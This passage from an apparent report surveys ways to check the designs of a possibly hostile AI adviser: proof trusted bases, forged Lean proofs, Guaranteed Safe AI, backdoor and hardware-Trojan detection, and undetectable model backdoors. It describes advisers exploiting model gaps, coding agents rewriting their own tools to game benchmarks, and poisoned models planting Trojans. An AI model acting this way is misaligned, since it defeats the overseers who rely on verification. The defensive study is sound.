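The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to establish its claimed result. For xv6, it includes the Rocq checker, the command that lists the axioms, the Sail model and its translation into Rocq, and a script that copies the kernel's bytes into the proof. It also includes the researchers' own models of memory, devices and power failures, and the statement of the theorem. An assumption in these models or in the statement can make the theorem vacuous, as the assumption of a fresh disk at every reboot once did.

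The definitions behind the final theorem take up 4,627 lines, excluding the Sail hardware model and the kernel's bytes. The Sail model adds 21,212 lines. People therefore have to get about 26,000 lines right, which is less than 2% of the whole development but four times the length of the kernel's source code, although many projects can share one hardware model.

A failed proof can reveal some errors in a hardware model, as it did with the deleted memory mapping, but not errors that make the model better behaved than real hardware, because those only make the proof easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich looked for such errors by running 77 short test programs on QEMU, a physical circuit board and a simulated chip, and found 35 differences from their model. For instance, the modelled disk always completed requests in order, while QEMU's disk could reorder them. They corrected the model and the proofs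 that depended on it, but they acknowledge that the tests do not cover every case.

The definition of a programming language is also part of the trusted base. Zhai and colleagues found that an early version of their Python definition gave 1 as the remainder of 7 divided by −3, where Python gives −2. A program proved correct using that definition could still have gone wrong when it ran.

### Flaws in proved software

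Two cases from 2026 show how software can fail despite a proof. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that unpacking a compressed file always restores the original. Over a weekend, an AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. It also found a flaw in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified. That flaw could let an attacker disable the program. In April, Lean (2026) released a fix for a memory error of this kind in the runtime.

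The second case is more worrying for anyone who expects a dishonest adviser, because the flaw was in the proof checker. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes a project published in July that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the false proof and reported that it used no axioms. A separately written checker, nanoda, also accepted it. According to Lean's release note (2026), nanoda did not have Lean's bug, but the forged proof exploited a different bug in nanoda.

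Lean's developers fixed the bug within days. Brossard points out that anyone who had used Lean to certify aircraft or car software would need to recheck those proofs with the corrected version. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". (The kernel of a proof tool is its checker.)

The forgery was discovered in three days, partly because a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would be astonishing. A forged proof that a valve program is safe would look like thousands of genuine proofs. Engineers can reduce the risk by using several checkers, though two checkers accepted this forgery. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have had an agent port their whole development from Rocq to Lean, so a forger would need a flaw in each of two quite different systems. For the valve program, engineers can also write their own short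 program to try all 100 million combinations, a test that doesn't depend on any proof checker.

### Timing, side channels and the built object

The valve rules measure time in cycles, not milliseconds. If the processor stalls for a minute between two readings, the program will still open the valve on the fifth high reading, but a minute late. Engineers can separately prove a limit on how long each cycle takes, or add a watchdog, an independent timer that opens the valve if the program stops sending signals.

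A side channel is an unintended way a system reveals information, such as through the time it takes to respond or the power it draws. Suppose the maintenance port checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one. An intruder can work out the password by measuring which guesses take longest to fail. A proof that the port rejects every wrong password would still be valid, because it doesn't cover how long the port takes to respond.

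Engineers must also check that the controller runs the program they proved correct. They can compare the bytes in its memory with the bytes the proof covers. The proof also assumes that the chip behaves like its model, but the chip is harder to inspect. A defective transistor, or a hidden circuit that someone added at the factory, could make that assumption false.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof from software to the effects that AI systems have on the world. The approach combines a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect their surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks that the outputs meet the specification. For the pressure vessel, the world model would include the burner, the steam and the valve, and the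 specification might require the pressure to stay below 15 bar.

The guarantee does not have to be absolute. A verifier could show, for example, that the probability of a burst vessel is below some limit. The guarantee could also cover only a short period, after which the system would shut down unless the verifier approved it again.

To deal with hidden choices, Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the adviser should have to prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists. It could then only give that solution or refuse. This would work for the 12-row table that counts high readings, because only one table is correct once the engineers specify what each stored count means and when the valve must open and stay shut. Most larger designs have many correct versions, and for those Ammann suggests limiting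 how much information the adviser's choice can carry. Fischer's random restriction is one way to do that.

### Whether the physical world can be modelled

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not cause the landing software of the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021, to fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a short circuit would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. He also notes that self-driving cars come with no proof that they will not crash, despite the money and lives at stake.

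Ammann replies that an inexact model can still support a guarantee if its errors are all on the safe side. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation. The earlier pressure vessel calculation, for example, shows that the pressure stays below 13.1 bar, assuming only that it rises by at most 2 bar per second and that the valve opens within half a second. The calculation does not predict the pressure at any moment, and its conclusion still holds if the real burner raises the pressure more slowly.

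The guarantee is then only as good as those two limits. Suppose corrosion slows the valve so that it takes two seconds to open. The pressure could reach

12 + 2 × (0.05 + 2) = 16.1 bar

which is more than the 15 bar the vessel can withstand. No proof about the program would reveal this. Ammann's answer is to monitor the system in use and switch to a safer mode when it departs from the model. Engineers could time the valve at every inspection and shut down the burner if it takes longer than 1.45 seconds to open, the point at which the pressure could reach 15 bar.

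The proof and the monitor deal with different failures. The proof covers every input to the program, which no monitor could test in advance, and the monitor checks the physical assumptions the proof relies on. One commenter on Ammann's post, who supports monitoring, therefore goes too far in arguing that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Another more fairly objects that "guaranteed" is a misleading name for one layer of protection among several.

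A hostile adviser makes errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose the valve sticks in the cold and the model does not include temperature. An adviser that knew this could design a burner schedule that lets the valve cool before raising the pressure, and the schedule would still pass the proof. The limit on opening time therefore has to hold under the worst conditions that any design could create, which may be much harsher than normal service.

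The approach is limited by how well people understand the system. Dickson argues that nobody could prove a DNA sequence harmless without simulating a human body. Ammann replies that it might be enough to show that none of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, although this test would also reject some useful gene therapies and is not yet possible. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds considers such biological modelling far beyond the state of the art. Ammann accepts that the approach suits well-understood systems and would not work for chatbots. A pressure vessel is a good candidate because engineers can measure the few quantities that matter and add a margin to each.

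### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, started the programme, and Ammann now directs it. ARIA originally planned to develop AI systems that could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

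The plan has changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so it was no longer worth funding a separate team to train specialised ones. ARIA cancelled that part and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI and will end in late 2027.

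Its first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack the results. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent. Its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles such as a helicopter.

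Ammann expects to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. Starting with software makes sense when AI is making cyberattacks easier. It also avoids most of Dickson's objection, because a firewall deals with digital messages that engineers can specify exactly. The programme will have done little to answer that objection until it has also verified physical systems.

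## Searching code and circuits for hidden functions

The proof tool rejects the backdoored valve program because the backdoor breaks a rule the engineers wrote. It would accept a hidden function that breaks none of their rules, such as one that sends the plant's pressure records to an outsider through the maintenance port. Many designs are also too large to prove correct. Engineers therefore search the design for functions it should not have. They match every part to a requirement, look for logic that normal operation never uses, trace which inputs can affect critical outputs, compare the design with an independently made version, and check the tools that turn source code into the finished product.

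### Accounting for every part

Reviewers can find omissions by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. To find surplus functions, such as the valve's 24-bit comparison, they look for code that doesn't trace back to any requirement.

If a comment describes the pattern as the code of a disconnected sensor, the engineers can check the sensor's data sheet. Even if the sensor does send this code, the valve should open when a sensor fails, according to their hazard analysis, so the comment would not justify keeping it shut. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to AI systems that review code changes. Its reviewer treats everything a change's author wrote, including comments, documentation and tests, as claims to verify against the rest of the code.

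Static analysis can do part of this work. For example, a tool can list every number that the program compares with an input, and the list would include the 24-bit pattern. Tools that look only for familiar warning signs do much worse. In *ROSA*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) tested Stringer, which looks for suspicious text such as built-in passwords, and it found four of 17 backdoors. Chen and colleagues ran the standard security checks of CodeQL, a static analyser, on 21 unsafe code changes, and the checks identified none of the flaws that made them unsafe.

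### Logic that normal operation never uses

Coverage tools record which parts of a program run during testing. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to investigate any code that never runs during requirements-based tests, and to remove it if it has no purpose.

If the tests miss the valve's trigger, the coverage tool will report that the comparison with the 24-bit pattern was never true. Coverage reports can therefore expose a backdoor whose trigger is too rare for ordinary tests to hit. The engineers need to measure each condition separately, because a line of code can contain several and may run even though one of them never takes effect.

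Most code that rarely runs is harmless. The code that handles disagreeing sensors, for instance, runs only when a sensor fails. The engineers can write a test for it from the sensor rule, and the coverage report will then show that it ran. They cannot write such a test for the 24-bit comparison, because no rule defines the correct result.

### Which inputs can affect the valve

Information-flow analysis traces which inputs can influence which outputs. It follows data as the program copies it and calculates with it, and it must also follow the conditions that decide which code runs. In the backdoored valve program, the trigger affects the valve command only by deciding which branch runs, so a tool that ignores conditions would miss it.

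The engineers need to know that the only thing that matters about a pressure reading is whether it is above the limit. Learning that readings affect the valve is not enough, since they do so in the correct program too. For the original program with one sensor, the engineers can use a solver to look for a stored count and two readings, both above the limit, that lead to different commands. The correct program has no such pair. For the backdoored program, the solver can return a count of four, with the trigger and any other high reading as the pair, because the valve opens for the ordinary reading but stays shut for the trigger.

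This check does not use the opening rule, so it would expose the trigger even if the engineers had written that rule badly. A similar check would catch the function that leaks pressure records. It would require two runs that differ only in their pressure records to send the same messages through the maintenance port.

Large programs are harder to check this way. Tools usually err on the side of reporting influences that cannot occur, so in a program with thousands of connected parts, almost every input may appear to affect almost every output. The results are easier to use when the program is divided into small parts with narrow inputs.

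### Fuzzing for unexpected behaviour

A fuzzer runs a program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs. Modern fuzzers such as AFL++ record which code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and make small changes to them. Kokkonis and colleagues explain that recent versions can also split a long comparison into single-byte comparisons. The fuzzer can then keep each input that matches one more byte of the valve's three-byte trigger, so it needs at most 256 attempts per byte, or 768 in all.

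A fuzzer that reaches a backdoor's trigger must also detect the behaviour that follows. Fuzzers normally detect crashes, but the backdoored program keeps running while it holds the valve shut. Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool, ROSA, that instead monitors system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. ROSA first collects examples of normal behaviour in a short run. In a longer run, it pairs each new input with a similar one from the collection and reports a possible backdoor if the two lead to different system calls.

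In sudo, for example, a Unix program that lets one user run commands as another, a wrong password normally produces an error message. If somebody has built in a secret password, entering it runs the command instead, which requires different system calls. ROSA found all 17 backdoors in the test collection, seven of them authentic, in an hour and a half on average. People had to inspect about seven suspicious behaviours per program. Stringer was faster but raised 44 times as many false alarms.

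ROSA would probably miss the relief-valve backdoor. It was built for backdoors that give an intruder access, which have to make system calls that the program would not otherwise make. The valve backdoor only withholds a command, and many controllers have no operating system whose calls a tool could record. If the engineers instead had the fuzzer report any run that breaks the valve's opening rule, the fuzzer would probably find the trigger within seconds.

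### Comparing versions

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and reports every difference in their outputs. The engineers could ask another team to write a valve program from the same four rules. Random inputs would rarely show a difference, but a solver can search for one. With a program this small, the engineers can also compare the two versions on all 100 million input combinations.

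The comparison is of little use if both versions have the same flaw. *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that an AI model may fail to notice the kinds of vulnerability that models of its own family tend to write. Two programs from related models could also contain the same mistake, or the same backdoor if somebody had poisoned data used to train both models. Comparison with a version written by an unrelated model or a person provides better evidence.

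Backdoors can also be detected by comparing a program with an older version of itself. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents LILY, a tool that fuzzes each changed program for ten minutes. It reports a backdoor only if an input makes the new version produce a set of system calls that it does not produce in ordinary use and that the old version does not produce for the same input. Either condition alone would have raised a false alarm in at least 10% of the runs on harmless changes. Requiring both reduced the rate to 0.2%.

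LILY detected backdoors in 90% of runs on single changes to a program and in 83% of runs on whole new releases, where the false-alarm rate was 4.3%. It also identifies which lines to inspect. In 2011, attackers replaced the official download of vsFTPd, a file server, with a backdoored copy. The copy differed from the previous release by 1,407 lines, and LILY narrowed these down to seven.

These rates apply to backdoors in code the fuzzer could reach, since LILY found each one at least once in 20 attempts. On real changes to the same projects, the fuzzer reached only about 32% of the changed lines on average, mostly because the projects' own testing set-ups were limited. LILY also cannot find a backdoor that was already in the older version. An adviser's first design has no older version, so engineers would have to search it in other ways.

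### Trusting the compiler

A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a processor runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. When it compiled a new version of itself, it copied into that version both the code that added the backdoor and the code that did this copying. Thompson could then delete this code from the compiler's source. Anyone who read the source of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong, but every new version of the compiler would still add the backdoor.

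David A. Wheeler worked out a test for this in 2005, which he called diverse double-compiling. Suppose the engineers suspect compiler A and have its source code. They need a second compiler, B, from an unrelated developer, and proceed as follows:

1. They use B to compile A's source. The result, A1, contains different machine code from A, because B translates differently, but it should behave as A's source says.
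2. They use A1 to compile A's source again, which produces A2.
3. They use A to compile its own source and compare the result with A2, byte by byte.

If A faithfully implements its source code, A and A1 compile that source into identical machine code. If A contains Thompson's trick, it inserts the trick when it compiles its own source. A2 lacks the trick, so its bytes differ from those of the copy A produces.

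B can be slow and produce inefficient code, as long as it translates A's source correctly and does not contain the same trick. But A must always produce the same output from the same input, and many compilers need adjusting first because they insert things like the date into their output. In his 2009 doctoral dissertation, Wheeler applied the test to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, and to a small Lisp compiler, where it exposed a planted trick.

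A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but someone still has to read the source. Engineers can also avoid having to trust the compiler by checking the machine code itself, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for xv6. An exhaustive test of the compiled valve program would expose a trigger the compiler had added.

An AI adviser creates a similar problem one step earlier, because it turns a request into source code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes attacks on coding agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools to score better on a benchmark. After practising on a poisoned benchmark, agents began to load data files unsafely on new tasks where a safe method would have been enough. A benchmark meant to make agents insert backdoors was less successful and did not fully work on all three systems tested. Wheeler's comparison does not work for advisers,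 because two uncompromised ones will write different programs for the same request. Engineers have to check the programs instead.

### How a programmer found the xz backdoor

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, was measuring the speed of a database when he noticed that remote logins to his computer used too much processor time. A login that should have taken about 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He traced the delay to xz Utils, a compression package that is part of most Linux systems, and on 29 March he reported on a public mailing list that it contained a backdoor. The backdoor would have let its owner run commands on affected computers through OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins.

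The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had contributed to the project for about two years and become one of its maintainers. The backdoor reached test versions of several Linux systems but few computers in everyday use. Nobody had found it by reviewing the code. Kokkonis and colleagues describe this and similar cases as attacks stopped only by luck and manual review.

Fuzzing would probably not have found the xz backdoor. It responded only to commands signed with the attacker's secret key, so no tester could have triggered it. The attackers had also switched off the project's automatic fuzzing, according to Kokkonis and colleagues. LILY would have caught three older attacks in most of its runs, but it was not tested on xz.

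Comparing the published package with the project's public source code would have been more useful, because the package contained a script, missing from the public source, that activated the backdoor during the build. Reproducible builds, in which people independently compile the same source and check that the results are identical, would not have revealed the backdoor if everyone had started from the infected package. The engineers who receive a valve program should therefore compile it themselves from the same files they reviewed.

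Freund found the backdoor only because it was slow. A single extra comparison in the valve program takes a few billionths of a second, and nobody would notice the delay.

### How well AI systems find planted backdoors

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how well AI systems do this kind of search. BinaryAudit, from the software company Quesma, uses machine code, which is much harder to read than source code. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues added backdoors to web servers and other network programs (*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, 2026). They gave AI agents the compiled programs and tools for analysing them, and the agents usually had to identify the function containing the backdoor. The backdoors were fairly simple, and a skilled person could have spotted them without much trouble.

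Chen and colleagues collected source code changes that left real projects vulnerable, mostly by undoing part of a genuine security fix, and tested an AI reviewer called PRGuard on them. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) planted 208 attacks in ten projects and ran each one to confirm that it worked. The table compares the results with those for LILY, which uses no AI.

| System | Material | Flaws detected | False alarms on clean code |
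|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (BinaryAudit) | Machine code | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, highest setting (BinaryAudit) | Machine code | 46% | 0% |
| PRGuard with GPT-5.5 (Chen and colleagues) | Source code changes | 68% (43 of 63) | 10% (5 of 50) |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek v4-pro (Chen and colleagues) | Source code changes | 78% (49 of 63) | 8% (4 of 50) |
| Six AI reviewers (Wang and colleagues) | Source code changes | 42% to 79% | Not reported |
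| LILY, no AI | Source code changes | 90% | 0.2% |

The BinaryAudit figures come from Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, where Claude Opus 4.6 also found 49%. The rows cover different kinds of flaws, so they are not directly comparable. LILY looked only for backdoors that give access to a system, while many of the flaws that PRGuard missed were missing protections, which produce no unusual behaviour for a fuzzer to detect. None of the tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

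False alarms matter most when people check many programs. Suppose one program in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and a company checks 100,000 programs with an AI that finds 49% of backdoors and flags 17% of clean programs. It will find 49 of the 100 backdoors and raise about 17,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 350 will be real. This is why Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. Their agents reported problems in clean programs 28% of the time. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks saw about 30% false positives for ordinary vulnerabilities from models including Anthropic's Mythos, but the rate fell once the models had more information about the company's systems.

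Engineers checking one valve program can investigate every alarm, so missed backdoors are the larger problem for them. The AI systems had often detected the flaws they failed to report. In one BinaryAudit task, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function with the backdoor and identified that it ran commands. It then treated this as a normal feature and moved on without tracing the commands to their source, the network. PRGuard with GPT-5.5 correctly described all 37 flaws in one group of changes but blocked only 26 of the changes. Wang and colleagues describe a reviewer that detected two dangerous changes to a login system but classified them as a deliberate compromise between security and convenience.

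Engineers could get more from such a system by asking it for facts and making the judgements themselves. They might ask it to list every condition that can keep the valve shut at high pressure, with the requirement that justifies each one. The list would probably include the 24-bit comparison even if the model classified it as harmless.

An AI reviewer can also block a flawed change without identifying the flaw. Chen and colleagues tested CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, on 14 changes that lacked a necessary protection. It blocked nine but identified the missing protection in only three. In the other six cases, a developer could have fixed the problems CodeRabbit reported and resubmitted the change with the protection still missing. PRGuard with DeepSeek also blocked nine and identified the missing protection in all nine. PRGuard looks at related code outside the change, such as another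 function that does the same job and has the protection.

A hostile author can also put text in the code to mislead an AI reviewer. *The End of Code Review* notes that no complete defence against this exists. Removing comments before the review would help, but a program can contain text elsewhere.

### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a backdoor in a chip design or a manufactured chip. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Consensus Decoding* that a company can patch flawed software but has to remanufacture a flawed chip, which often costs millions of dollars. Removing a Trojan is therefore much cheaper before the design goes to the factory.

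A chip's design usually starts as code in a hardware description language such as Verilog. A synthesis program turns this code into a network of logic gates and one-bit storage circuits called flip-flops. Other programs arrange these parts into a layout, which the factory uses to make the chip. A Trojan could enter at any of these stages.

AI models that write Verilog can introduce Trojans themselves. Yang and colleagues studied models that added a Trojan when a request contained a certain word or sentence, because an attacker had poisoned their training data. The resulting circuits still passed their functional tests. Their defence first reduces each request to what the circuit must do, leaving out remarks about style or quality. It then compares the model's predictions for the full and reduced requests, and gives more weight to the reduced request where the predictions differ sharply. This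 lowered the attacks' success rate from 89% to under 3% in three small models.

The method assumes that attackers put the trigger in wording that does not affect the circuit's function, as they did in the attacks tested. It also requires control over how the model generates its answer, which users of a commercial model often lack. These users can still limit their requests to functional requirements.

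At the design stage, engineers can check hardware with the same methods they use for software. Unused circuit identification, for example, looks for logic that never affected a result during testing, much as a coverage tool does for a program. *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018), a survey, cites this method and a related one called VeriTrust, along with later papers that present Trojans built to defeat them. If an attacker knows about either method, a clean result from it is therefore only weak evidence that the design contains no Trojan. The survey also cites work on proof-carrying hardware, where the supplier must deliver a proof that the buyer can check.

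After synthesis, an equivalence checker can prove that the network of gates computes the same results as the Verilog code. The check would expose a Trojan that the synthesis program added, just as Wheeler's comparison exposes a compromised compiler. It would not expose a Trojan already in the Verilog code, because the gates would reproduce it.

### VeriChat

In *VeriChat*, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant that answers questions about hardware security and runs checking tools on a design. They demonstrated it on a small component of AES, a standard encryption method. The component contained a Trojan that was triggered by a particular sequence of three bytes and then leaked the secret key one bit at a time through a status light. Three random bytes have a 1 in 2²⁴ chance of matching that sequence, the same chance as for the valve's trigger.

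VeriChat first checked the syntax and found no errors. It then ran a synthesis program, which produced seven more flip-flops than the component should have needed. Two counted the trigger bytes, one recorded that the Trojan was active, three counted the leaked bits, and one controlled the status light. Next, VeriChat wrote a simulation that fed in random data, an incomplete trigger and finally the full one. The key leaked over eight cycles, but the encryption component otherwise worked normally.

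The AI could read the three trigger bytes in the Verilog code, so it did not need the simulation to find them. The extra flip-flops were a more independent clue, but they were easy to spot only because the component does a standard job and engineers know roughly how much memory it needs. Nobody has such a figure for a new kind of design. Counting flip-flops would also miss the valve backdoor, since comparing a reading with a fixed pattern needs no extra memory.

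Finally, VeriChat used a model checker to test whether the circuit could break a rule that the status light must stay off for eight cycles after the trigger. Writing a suitable set of rules took three attempts. The checker reported a violation at the first step of its search, which is surprisingly early for a Trojan that needs three bytes to activate. The search may have started from a state that the circuit never reaches after a normal reset. If so, the simulation is better evidence of the leak than the formal result.

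The rule also named the trigger, so it would not help engineers who had not already found the trigger. They could instead use a solver to search for two runs with the same data but different keys in which the status light behaves differently. If the solver finds no such pair, the light reveals nothing about the key, whatever the trigger is.

The researchers who found the Trojan had also planted it, as Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* points out. Their demonstration shows that the tools work together on a known Trojan, but it does not give a detection rate. In a separate test of VeriChat's answers to 40 questions, about 12% of its factual claims were wrong.

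### AI-written test plans

An AI could also write the tests that look for hidden faults in a chip. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, tried to measure how well this works. They made four faulty versions of each of 31 circuits, 124 in total. Each fault weakened a security rule, and they confirmed that legal inputs could reveal every fault. They then asked three AI models for test plans 1,860 times.

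The models' provider accepted 1,857 of the responses as correctly formatted, but only nine plans met the rules of the software meant to run them. Nearly all the others failed because they broke a rule about resetting the circuit, which the models had not been given. Even the sample plan the researchers used to check their set-up broke this rule. The result is therefore almost no help in judging how well AI models write tests, and Xiao and colleagues drew no conclusions about this.

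Engineers who looked only at the format check would have believed that 99.8% of the plans were usable. To avoid this mistake, they can first test the whole process with one plan they know is good and one faulty circuit it should reject.

Xiao and colleagues also ran a fixed set of tests written without AI. It caught 36 of the 124 faults with 32 test steps, 75 with 64 steps and 78 with 128. Going from 64 to 128 steps caught only three more faults, so catching the remaining 46 probably requires tests aimed at the particular rule that each one breaks.

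### Comparing silicon with the layout

A factory could add a Trojan to a chip whose design was clean. Engineers can look for one by comparing the chip's power use and timing with those of a chip they trust, but a small Trojan may change these less than normal manufacturing variation does. They can also grind the chip down, image its circuit with an electron microscope, and use software to compare the images with the layout.

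Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested the method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on four chips, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Making chips with real Trojans would have been expensive, so one team made small changes to the layout files instead, and the other looked for places where the chips and the files no longer matched. The second team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small standard blocks that make up a digital chip. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which suggests that the most advanced chips, with much smaller features, would be harder to check.

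Many industrial controllers use older chips with larger features, so the method could suit the relief valve's controller. Because imaging destroys the chip, the engineers would have to examine a sample and assume that the chips they install are the same. They would also need a trustworthy layout, because if the adviser had put the Trojan in the original design, the chip would match the layout and the comparison would not reveal it.

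## Checking designs that contain trained neural networks

Engineers can't usefully ask what a single number in a neural network is for, as they can with the 24-bit pattern in the valve program. Suppose the adviser's burner controller uses a network to set the heat based on the steam demand, the pressure and a few other readings. The network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, called weights, then adds the results and one more fixed number. A ReLU neuron then passes on this total, or zero if the total is negative. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit the training data.

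Engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements, because a behaviour such as reducing the heat above 11 bar depends on many weights, which also contribute to other behaviour. Most methods for searching code therefore fail on the network. Almost every weight takes part in every calculation, so a coverage tool finds no unused logic. Tracing which readings influence the heat reveals little, because they all can. Comparing two versions of the network weight by weight doesn't help either, because training runs that start from different random numbers produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with them.

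A network also comes with ordinary code, and loading a model file can run malware hidden in it. Malware scanners can look for this malware, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, but they do not detect a backdoor in the weights.

### The undetectability theorem

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases no practical test can detect such a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays a supplier to train a classifier, a network that sorts loan applications into those to approve and those to refuse. The supplier keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as in the last digits of the amount. With a similar backdoor in the burner controller, an attacker could turn up the heat by altering the last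 digits of a few sensor readings.

Write the two classes as 1 and −1, and let h be the classifier that honest training would produce and g the backdoored one. For any input x, the key gives a nearby input x′ for which

g(x′) = −g(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish g from h noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the tester can see.

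With query access, the tester can choose inputs and observe the outputs but cannot look inside. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a supplier can put an undetectable backdoor of this kind in any classifier. Even a tester who can query both g and h cannot feasibly find a single input on which they differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Software companies use such signatures to show that an update comes from them.

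With full access, the tester also receives the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. In this case, the proof covers only two simple kinds of network. One uses random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen waves, and the other has a single layer of random ReLU neurons between input and output. For the Fourier networks, the proof relies on the assumption that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which is true if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For the ReLU networks, it relies on the assumption that nobody can efficiently find a small group of points, all linked to each other, hidden in a large set of randomly linked points.

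This does not show that all backdoors in networks are undetectable. The full-access proof does not cover the deep networks that most developers train, and a tester who can read the weights might find a backdoor that is hidden only from queries. Goldwasser and colleagues also expect that attackers who poison the training data would probably leave statistical traces. The theorem is about how the difficulty of detection grows with size, so a slow but thorough test may still work on a small network. It also does not settle whether engineers can make a backdoor harmless without finding it.

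### Whether the 2026 lattice results weaken the theorem

AI systems found several attacks on lattice cryptography in 2026, so the theorem's assumptions are worth rechecking. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had weakened HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme. The estimated work to recover a key for the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, while larger versions remained impractical to attack. The query-access proof requires only one secure signature scheme, so a supplier could choose one that doesn't use lattices.

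On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some problems about structured lattices, whose extra regularities make encryption faster. A panel of 21 cryptographers found that it falls far short of breaking the current US standards, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard some logic problems are.

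The Fourier proof relies on problems about general lattices, which lack the extra structure, so these attacks do not appear to affect it. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its other three papers had increased its confidence in unstructured lattices. The proof for ReLU networks does not depend on lattices.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways to neutralise a backdoor. In one, the customer supplies the random numbers for training and demands a proof that the supplier ran the agreed procedure correctly. This works if the supplier provides only computing power, but an adviser that designs a burner controller may also choose the data and the training method. In another, the customer trains the finished network a little further, but signature-based backdoors survive this.

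Their third method adds random noise to each input and combines the network's answers. This can mask a trigger that depends on tiny changes, if the noise is larger than those changes. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) add in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that the attacker can corrupt the answers for every input near a chosen target, so that averaging over its neighbours still gives the wrong answer.

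Their alternative is to query the network on random, ordinary inputs far from the target and calculate the answer from its outputs. They illustrate this with a faulty program that adds and subtracts, keeping only the last three digits of each result. Suppose it is wrong for 15% of inputs, scattered at random, including 20 + 30. To find that sum, the user picks a random number, say 47, and asks for 20 + 47, which is 67, and 30 − 47, which is 983 because negative results count down from 1,000. The user then asks for 67 + 983 and gets 050, the correct answer. All three steps are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of error falls to about 1%.

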